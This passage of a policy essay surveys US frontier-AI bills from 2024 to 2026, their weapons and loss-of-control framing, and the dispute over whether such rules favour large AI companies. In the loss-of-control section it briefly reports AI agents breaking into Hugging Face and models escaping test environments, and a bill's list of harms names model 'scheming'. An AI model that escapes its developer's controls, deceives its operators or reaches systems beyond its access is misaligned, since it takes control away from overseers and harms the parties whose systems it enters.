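In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (independent) published a framework for overseeing frontier models. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Reed), which announced the framework, lists biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The senators limited the plan to models more advanced than any yet built, so no product then on sale would have needed a licence.

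*Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* proposed tiered licences. A developer could release a low-risk model openly but might have to limit a riskier one to vetted customers. Two years later, Anthropic voluntarily placed much the same limit on its release of Mythos. The senators gave Congress four options for a regulator: a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or an interagency committee modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The existing committee reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks, and the law keeps the companies' filings confidential, so a licensing body that copied it closely would have worked largely in private.

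In December 2024 the four senators, joined by the Democrat Maggie Hassan, turned the framework into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. It would have given the job to a new office in the Commerce Department. As evidence of the danger, the bill cites warnings from eight sources, including the Defense Department, the intelligence community and Argonne National Laboratory, that AI could enable biological, chemical, cyber, radiological or nuclear weapons. Like the extinction statement of 2023, this finding relies on the authority of its sources. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

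### Testing at the Energy Department, 2025

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the questioning of Amodei in 2023, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under their bill, the Energy Department would test models in a classified programme. Developers could not release a covered model without taking part, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

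The list of harms is unusually broad for a bill built around the nuclear weapons department. It covers loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, "scheming" (a model deceiving the people who run it), and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market.

The department would give developers formal risk reports and use the results to plan permanent rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* highlights the most controversial clause, which tells the department to propose options "including potential nationalization" if testing suggests that superintelligence is likely to arise. Congress did something similar in 1946, when it made the government the sole owner of fissile material, and private companies could not own any until 1964. Nationalizing an AI company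 would be an extraordinary measure by any definition, but the senators asked only for a plan, which Congress could debate and reject.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, the draft would require large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, and pay licensed outside auditors to check their work. The draft would also require employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*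 (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. With their four cosponsors, they were three Republicans and three Democrats. The new bill did not include the workforce sections or the whistleblower protections.

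Most of the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The first cause it lists is help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Fifty casualties is a low threshold for a weapon of mass destruction, but the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed or sickened 22 people, would not have reached it. Their clean-up costs might have met the damage threshold.

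Under the FRONTIER Act, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The largest companies must also keep a permanent auditor. The maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules is $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, including its use inside the company that built it, after finding in writing that a catastrophe was imminent. An order would last 45 days at first and 90 once final, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer would get a quick hearing at which the government would have to prove its case. Lutnick gave Anthropic no such finding, time limit or hearing in June. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including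 the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. The bill therefore treats some dangers as grounds for emergency action, but subjects that action to rules a court could enforce.

### Three bills in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

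Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require the least, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), had complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. On this view, Schiff's licence would add less new control than its reputation as the harshest-sounding remedy suggests, and its main effect might be to make existing control visible.

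The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, who first outlined their plans in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, whereas the other two bills rely on independent organizations. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this power would let it ban fully automated AI research.

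The table compares the main texts. A dash marks a point that the summaries do not cover.

| Proposal | Harms named | Agency | Main duties | Results | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney–Reed framework, April 2024 | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | Left open | Licence before release | — | Became the bill below |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | The same, plus radiological | Commerce | Review of frontier models | — | Lapsed in January 2025 |
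| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, infrastructure, civil liberties, jobs | Energy | Testing before release | Classified tests; risk reports to developers | Introduced, not passed |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Catastrophic risk, much as in state laws | Commerce | Safety frameworks, audits, incident reports | Frameworks public; incident reports confidential | Draft, replaced by FRONTIER |
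| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control | Commerce | The same, plus suspension orders | Frameworks and register public; incident reports confidential | Introduced; Trahan has revised it |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | — | Commerce | Approval before release | — | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Runaway self-improvement, harm to third parties | Commerce | Government standards, embedded evaluators, liability | — | Discussion draft |

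### From CBRN to cyber and loss of control

Congress's bills covered cyber from the start, with the December 2024 bill treating it as a kind of weapon, alongside nerve gas and the atomic bomb, two years before Mythos made it the White House's main concern. A June 2026 amendment from the office of Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, used the phrase "offensive cyber weapon" and listed the disruption of critical infrastructure separately (U.S. House, 2026). The second entry is probably more useful because it describes the damage, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of software is a weapon.

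Loss of control was not among the four threats of April 2024, but it appears in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, and by July 2026 proposed legislation would require developers to report it even if nobody was hurt. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft had already dropped the state laws' requirement of actual harm, as FPF notes, so they were not simply reacting to the news that followed. That news did add to lawmakers' concern. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also escaped from test environments. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that the founders of a new House caucus cited both. By then, ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* described the national security part of AI policy as cybersecurity, CBRNE (the E is for explosives) and loss of control.

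This last addition fits the weapons frame poorly, because a model can escape its developer without anyone intending harm. Such an escape resembles an industrial accident, unless one regards the model itself as the adversary. Legislators have not had to decide between these views, because a duty to report escapes makes sense under either.

A list of harms can also limit what the government may do. In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The list omits chemical and nuclear weapons,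 so the government could not block a model because of the risk of a nerve agent.

### Hazard levels from nuclear sites and laboratories

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) takes the comparison with weapons further than any of the bills. It names no author. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts the file, and the text's appeals to courage and to "the American people" sound like a politician's office, but neither fact establishes who wrote it. The missing name matters more than it would for a technical paper because the document claims to draw on "decades of national security expertise" and a reader cannot tell whose.

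Its main proposal is a common scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale and publish it within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and buildings. A third part would make military AI pass independent tests before use, as new weapons do, and allow penalties for contractors that hide serious risks.

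The proposed scale is modeled on the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. The Energy Department sorts facilities into three categories by how far the harm from an accident could reach. An accident could seriously affect people outside the site in category 1, people elsewhere on the site in category 2, and only people close by in category 3. Officials determine the category largely by comparing the amount of each radioactive material with a published threshold. Biosafety levels run from 1, for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for microbes such as Ebola. Anthropic drew on them for its own AI Safety Levels in 2023, so one company has already tried a version of the idea.

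Both systems exist mainly to prevent accidents, and separate rules cover guards, background checks and protection against theft. An AI scale built on them would therefore be a form of risk management, despite the weapons language, and would suit loss of control better than terrorism.

No one can measure how useful a model would be to a poisoner the way an inspector can weigh plutonium or doctors can learn what Ebola does from people who have caught it. Computing power is easy to count but only loosely related to danger, and Claude Opus 4 showed how long a developer can go without knowing whether its model has crossed a danger threshold. Anyone can also copy an open-weight model, whereas a facility stays in one place.

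Biosafety levels depend on the work as well as the microbe, a feature that would transfer well to AI, although the document does not mention it. A laboratory that tests a patient's blood for HIV needs fewer precautions than one that grows the virus in bulk. Similarly, a model could have a higher level when it runs unattended with internet access than when biologists use it under supervision.

### A civilian regulator or a security agency

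The anonymous document proposes that civilian and security agencies write the rules jointly. Trahan prefers a civilian regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors and receive the incident reports. Companies' safety frameworks and a register of the larger developers would be public. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the fines. Most of this would be difficult at an intelligence agency, because a state prosecutor without a clearance cannot bring a case on classified evidence.

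Supporters quoted in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, add two arguments. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, values audits and disclosure because they would keep Congress, the courts and the public informed. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, writing a few weeks after the scramble over Fable, thinks outside evaluation is a fast way to build capacity beyond "exec branch scrambles".

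The case for security agencies starts with their expertise, such as the Energy Department's in nuclear weapons and the NSA's in foreign hackers. The Energy Department's laboratories also employ chemists and biologists and own some of the world's largest computers. Speed is another argument. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a proposal by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies. That department already deals with attacks on infrastructure, while Commerce has little experience managing emergencies.

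However, a security agency tends to classify what it learns and may want the technology for itself. The Energy Department would also judge models from companies that already supply its laboratories.

Events in 2026 also weaken the case for civilian control. Lutnick runs a civilian department, and his export order was the least open measure of the year. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, he would appoint the under secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provides no money for the office. CAISI's record shows that such an office can do little when the White House wants something else. The written findings and hearings in Section 8 would probably protect companies and the public more than the choice of department would. It would be sensible for Commerce to make and publish the decisions, and for the security agencies to run the few tests that depend on secrets.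 Biden's 2024 memorandum divided the testing roughly this way.

All three December proposals would give the main role to the Commerce Department. The executive branch has instead given it to the NSA, under Executive Order 14409, and put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of the Super Intelligence Force.

### What weapons language offered both parties

Congress already had committees that dealt with weapons. Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when he signed the 2024 framework, and King sat on both that committee and the Intelligence Committee, so neither had to found a new committee or learn a new subject to claim a role. The pattern has continued. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI* describes a joint letter to the Director of National Intelligence from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat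 on Commerce, and Mike Rounds, a Republican who chairs the Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity.

Weapons language also comes with precedents. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models by pointing to nuclear energy, along with cars and medicine. He concedes that catastrophic effects such as AI-made bioweapons are "still theoretical", so his argument relies partly on precedent where evidence is not yet available.

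Concern about speech is probably the most important reason for Republicans to focus on weapons. Many of them regard rules on bias and misinformation as censorship, but hardly anyone would object on those grounds to stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Under the unsigned November framework, examiners would deal with national security, "not content moderation or business decisions". Obernolte and Trahan took a similar precaution in their June draft, which orders a study of how the government pressures AI companies over content.

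Focusing on weapons also helps divide authority between Congress and the states. ARI proposes that states keep the right to legislate on everything outside the three national security areas, which would give Congress a defined subject and leave chatbots and hiring software to the states. Perhaps for all these reasons, every American bill studied in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills by the think tank CSIS, covers CBRN risk, while much else in the bills' scope varies.

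Proposals that address more than weapons have mostly come from Democrats and progressives. Cantwell's six principles, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), cover catastrophic risks and "other AI harms". The Office of Sen. Warner's *A Framework for America’s AI Future* (2026) would make data centres report their energy and water use. PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a bill by two leading progressives to ban the technology. But some Republican proposals also address more than weapons. Hawley's bill includes civil liberties and labour markets, and Obernolte's draft includes layoffs.

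### Why none of the bills is law

Weapons language has not been enough to pass a law, though Congress has had since April 2024 to pass one. In 2025 Congress did pass the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act dealt with harm that had already happened to identifiable people, not with mass casualties, and it required little of the companies that build frontier models.

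The main dispute has been over state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. A deal seemed close in September 2026, when Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. Stan (2026) described the negotiators' draft in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups told Senate leaders in a letter published by ARI (2026) not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The draft is not among the three serious proposals that Hashim and colleagues listed in December. All sides agreed that the danger was grave but disagreed about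 who should have the power to deal with it, which calling AI a weapon does not settle.

Republican support also shrank as the remedies became stronger. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican sponsors in July. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, which makes it the only one of the three bills with support from both parties. Smalley considers it notable, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI, that seven of the 26 founders of the new House caucus are Republicans, but joining a caucus is much easier than voting to require licences.

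Meanwhile, the White House has been taking some of the same steps without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, which is close to a requirement Obernolte and Trahan had proposed to put into law. A president who can get this much by asking has little reason to sign a bill that would limit his discretion, as Section 8 would.

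Balzacq's distinction between moral support and a formal mandate fits Congress well. Many members have accepted that frontier AI belongs with weapons, and they repeat the list in bill after bill, but Congress as a whole has not given anyone the power to act on it. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a month before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when every pending bill lapses, so he was presumably thinking of the next Congress. Democrats will then be in control, and Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to legislate fast. One proposal is a select committee on AI, which would take the subject at least partly away from the committees that made weapons a convenient place to start.

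## Whether the weapons frame favours the largest AI companies

Most of the bills before Congress would apply to only a few companies, and some of those companies asked for regulation before Congress had proposed any. In 2023, Amodei called for compulsory testing and OpenAI advocated licences for frontier models. Critics suspect that the companies wanted rules their smaller rivals could not meet. Few legislators want to vote against a rule meant to stop a pathogen, so a weapons claim would be a good way to get such rules passed.

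The critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry, or part of it, steers the rules towards its own interest and away from the public's. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome regulation because it keeps newcomers out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture more broadly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. By that definition, companies can also capture policy by talking a legislature out of a rule it should have passed, but profiting from a good rule does not count as capture.

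*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives reasons to expect regulatory capture in AI. The technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know how little they understand turn to those companies for advice. When the advice concerns weapons, secrecy also reduces the number of people who can check it.

### Five mechanisms and the evidence for them

The accusation combines several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

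| Mechanism | How it would favour large companies | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Costly compliance | Tests and audits cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one | Small developers delay or abandon models because of the cost, while large ones carry on |
| Clearances and secure facilities | Established companies already have cleared staff and access to classified networks | A capable developer loses a contract or a review because it lacks them |
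| Private access to rule-makers | Companies can influence a rule before their rivals have seen it | A draft changes at one company's request, and absent rivals lose by it |
| Reliance on company expertise | Officials learn from the regulated companies what is dangerous and what is feasible | A rule follows a company's claims where independent evidence pointed elsewhere |
| Pressure against open-weight models | Nobody can recall published weights, so rules about controlling misuse suit closed models | Closed-model companies obtain restrictions on open models that tests have not shown to be dangerous |

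The public argument has produced little evidence of this kind. It has mostly been about motives, which are harder to establish.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against disaster. The bill warns that AI could enable the spread of "weapons of mass destruction, such as biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons", and it aimed to prevent harms including mass casualties from such weapons. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, but only if the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered expensive modifications of those models.

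Few startups could spend that much on one model, so the direct cost would have fallen on large companies. The makers of open-weight models had more to fear, because the bill also covered copies and modified versions, which are hard to control after release. A startup that built its product on a free model from Meta could also have suffered if Meta had decided the next one was too risky to release.

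OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic gave it cautious support after legislators had softened it. This suggests that most of these companies did not want the bill as a barrier against competitors.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 for a reason close to the opposite of the capture complaint. He wrote that by covering only the most expensive models it could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally dangerous. His objection weakens the case for rules against AI weapons that spare small companies, because a size threshold assumes that danger grows with size. If a small model trained on viral genomes could help design a pathogen, a rule about weapons should cover its developer too, as Biden's order did with its much lower threshold for biological models.

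Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as the later FRONTIER Act and sets the same thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage. SB 53 keeps the computing threshold, and its main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

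In May 2026, CSIS counted three models from xAI and OpenAI above the computing threshold. The true number is probably higher, because the count depends on public estimates and developers often don't publish the figures.

The revenue exemption deals with much of the complaint about compliance costs, but the law still places a heavier burden, relative to revenue, on growing challengers than on established leaders. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year whatever the size of the company (an invented figure). A startup with revenue of $20 million would have to spend a quarter of it, so exempting startups matters a great deal. A company that has just reached $500 million would spend 1 per cent, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend about 0.07 per cent. However, spending 1 per cent of revenue on compliance is unlikely to determine which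 companies survive.

The large companies mostly resisted SB 53 as well. Anthropic was the only major AI company to back it openly, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which also mentions reports that OpenAI used legal threats to pressure the bill's supporters. A California State Assembly analysis lists the trade association TechNet among the groups that opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement from their law, and CSIS cites both cases as signs that such measures are fragile when industry opposes them.

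Those removals are better evidence of industry influence than anything in the argument about barriers to competition. Whether they amount to capture depends on whether they left the public worse off. An independent check on a company's safety claims seems valuable, but there were few qualified evaluators in 2025, and a legislator could reasonably have decided to wait. CSIS also notes that the bills that became law were modest and mirror what the industry already does. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed had said that a large company might like such laws because it avoids new costs while its competitors have to come up to its level.

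### Sacks's accusation and Anthropic's reply

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). In the essay, he worried about signs of "situational awareness" in AI systems, which he took as a symptom of something in them that nobody can fully explain or predict. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

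Clark's essay was about the AI systems themselves, not terrorists, so the fear that provoked Sacks came from outside the weapons frame. But the law in the background did use that frame.

According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to the $500 million exemption in SB 53 and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

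Amodei's answer is a good one to the charge about startups, because a company trying to burden small rivals with paperwork would not ask legislators to exempt them. But most startups buy models rather than train frontier models, so they were never the main threat to Anthropic's business. The companies that might overtake it are well funded and would soon pass $500 million in revenue. Amodei's answer also confirms that Anthropic helped shape the law, which is one of the two parts of capture. Sacks would still need to show that the law was bad for the public.

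Amodei also listed Anthropic's federal work to show that the company and the administration were on the same side. The list included a $200 million defence agreement and the use of Claude on classified networks. Few small developers could have listed similar work, which is some evidence that the need for clearances and secure facilities favours large companies. But the advantage was fragile, as within months the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department's export order took its two newest models offline.

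Critics said that Anthropic had helped bring the export order on itself. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a *Financial Times* count of the words that Anthropic, OpenAI and their chief executives had published that year. About 5 in every 1,000 of Anthropic's words related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. If Anthropic's warnings were a strategy for getting favourable rules, the strategy failed in June. But companies can pursue strategies that fail, so the episode is better evidence of whether Anthropic benefited than of what it intended.

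The two men returned to the argument in August 2026. Amodei, responding to criticism made on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks replied that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted long waits for approval. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, grants that big restaurant chains comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but notes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is limited because opening a restaurant costs very little next to training a frontier model. That difference may even weaken Sacks's case, since one of Wei and colleagues' experts thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered to companies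 already paying for "billion-dollar training runs".

Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of businesspeople whose accusations of capture serve their own interests. But self-interest does not make either his accusation or Anthropic's warnings false.

### Open-weight models

The weapons frame puts more pressure on open-weight models than on small companies as such. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that users can cheaply retrain such a model to get around its safeguards. A closed model with knowledge of how to make a dangerous pathogen can pass a safety test because its developer has added a filter, but an open model with the same knowledge would fail a realistic test. The same rule for both could therefore keep the most capable open models off the market.

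The argument intensified in July 2026, when Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached the performance of the best American models at a much lower price and the Trump administration considered taking action. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that critics, including Sacks, saw a risk of regulatory capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

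Two days later, dozens of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter on Microsoft's website that opposes restrictions. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Anthropic was then the only frontier developer that had declined to sign.

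According to Quartz (2026), Sacks suggested that Anthropic was using safety to protect its closed-model business. In a post on Anthropic's website on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He acknowledged that such a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition", but said this had never been his goal. He wanted compulsory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones.

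The two sides were partly arguing about different weapons. The letter's case for openness is about cyberattacks, where a defender with the same model can find and fix a flaw, and it does not mention biology. Amodei's main counterexample is that an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and treatments take years to deliver. Both sides could be right about their own examples. Putting malware and pandemics in a single category makes it easy to apply a conclusion about one to the other.

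Amodei's proposal would not formally ban open-weight models, but its effect on them would depend on the standard for passing the tests. If testers judged each model with its safeguards removed, a capable open model might never pass. Amodei thinks new training methods may solve this, and that the test results should settle the question. An open-weight developer has reason to ask who would write the tests and whether closed models would also have to pass without their filters.

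Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia all signed the letter, so the dispute is not simply between large and small companies. Some signatories also had a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run them, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on. OpenAI signed only days after Axios described it as Anthropic's ally on the issue. That month in Massachusetts, OpenAI endorsed a weaker safety bill than Anthropic had. Anthropic's preferred bill would have required independent tests every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply.

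### Outside the room in August 2026

On 4 August the White House presented its unpublished testing framework to invited companies. Only a handful were in the briefing room, according to a source cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). Smaller and open-source developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

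Their complaint about access is fair, but the guests were not all large companies with closed models. Several smaller companies reportedly attended, as did Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models. Attending a briefing on a finished document is also weaker evidence of influence than having a chance to comment on the draft, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already had. The best test would be to compare that draft with the final version and see whose comments changed it, but outsiders cannot do this. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that there was "no visibility" into which organizations were shaping the framework.

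Open-weight models were reportedly left out of the 30-day review, which could help or hurt their makers. Nolan reports that some people expected the omission to help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. During the review, a model would be held in a high-security environment, and its developer's staff might have only limited access to it. A company with one important product could lose a good part of its lead as a result.

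On the other hand, a bank choosing between two models may prefer the one that the government has examined, even if the government never meant the examination to certify safety. Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. The harm to these companies would become visible if government contracts, insurers or large customers began to require a reviewed model. Until then, the exemption of open models from review counts somewhat against the idea that closed-model companies designed the framework to burden their open rivals.

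### What the companies lobby for

Wei and colleagues conducted their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, before either California bill reached Newsom. Experts cited agenda-setting as an important channel of influence in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and most did not think American AI policy had been captured.

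Parts of that account are out of date. One expert said AI companies were not seeking regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into a business. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so it has much more to protect.

The paper's lobbying figures are also old. The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them. Newer totals would not settle whether the weapons frame favours the largest companies either, because American disclosure forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not the side it took.

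More recent evidence suggests that companies still put most of their effort into opposing rules. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, searched 100 news articles from 2023 to 2025 for 27 patterns of corporate influence and found 249 instances. The most common kind was control of the narrative, and the dominant message was that regulation stifles innovation, not that AI is frightening. The articles covered European negotiations and international summits, so they are weak evidence about Washington, and the count includes only what journalists noticed. *The Closing Window* (2026) also predicts that companies will lobby against restraint, and cites Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

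*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a historical argument on the same side, observing that in recent decades large technology firms have rarely lobbied for new barriers to competition and have more often exploited existing rules. Its case against a central AI regulator rests partly on the concern that other groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, might want to use one to protect themselves from AI.

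Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one way companies might exploit their expertise, which is to overwhelm officials with technical material. They counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. If companies were using this tactic, their comments should have cited the most sources. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory that companies overwhelm officials in this way.

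Citations are an imperfect measure of influence because a frontier developer, unlike a university, can be believed without citing research, just by describing what its unreleased model did. Hansen and Nissenbaum attribute this kind of authority to specialists. The citation result also applies only to the open channel, which the White House did not use for its 2026 framework.

### Benefit and purpose

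A company can gain from a rule without having designed it for that reason. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, while bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their sales. A company that sincerely fears bioweapons and also sells a closed model has both kinds of reason, and may not know which is stronger.

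The government uses customer lists to choose trusted partners, which gives companies a reason to buy from a leading developer. This helps the developer's sales, but nobody has shown that any developer asked for the arrangement.

Evidence that a company intended to disadvantage its rivals might be something like an internal memo about them, or a request to remove an exemption for small firms. No such evidence has surfaced in these disputes, and Anthropic's public record on SB 53 suggests the opposite intent. The draft bill it circulated in October 2026 is more ambiguous. The bill would have let the government block a model only for a short list of imminent catastrophes. That would have benefited Anthropic, which had just had two models shut down without a hearing, but it would have given competitors the same protection.

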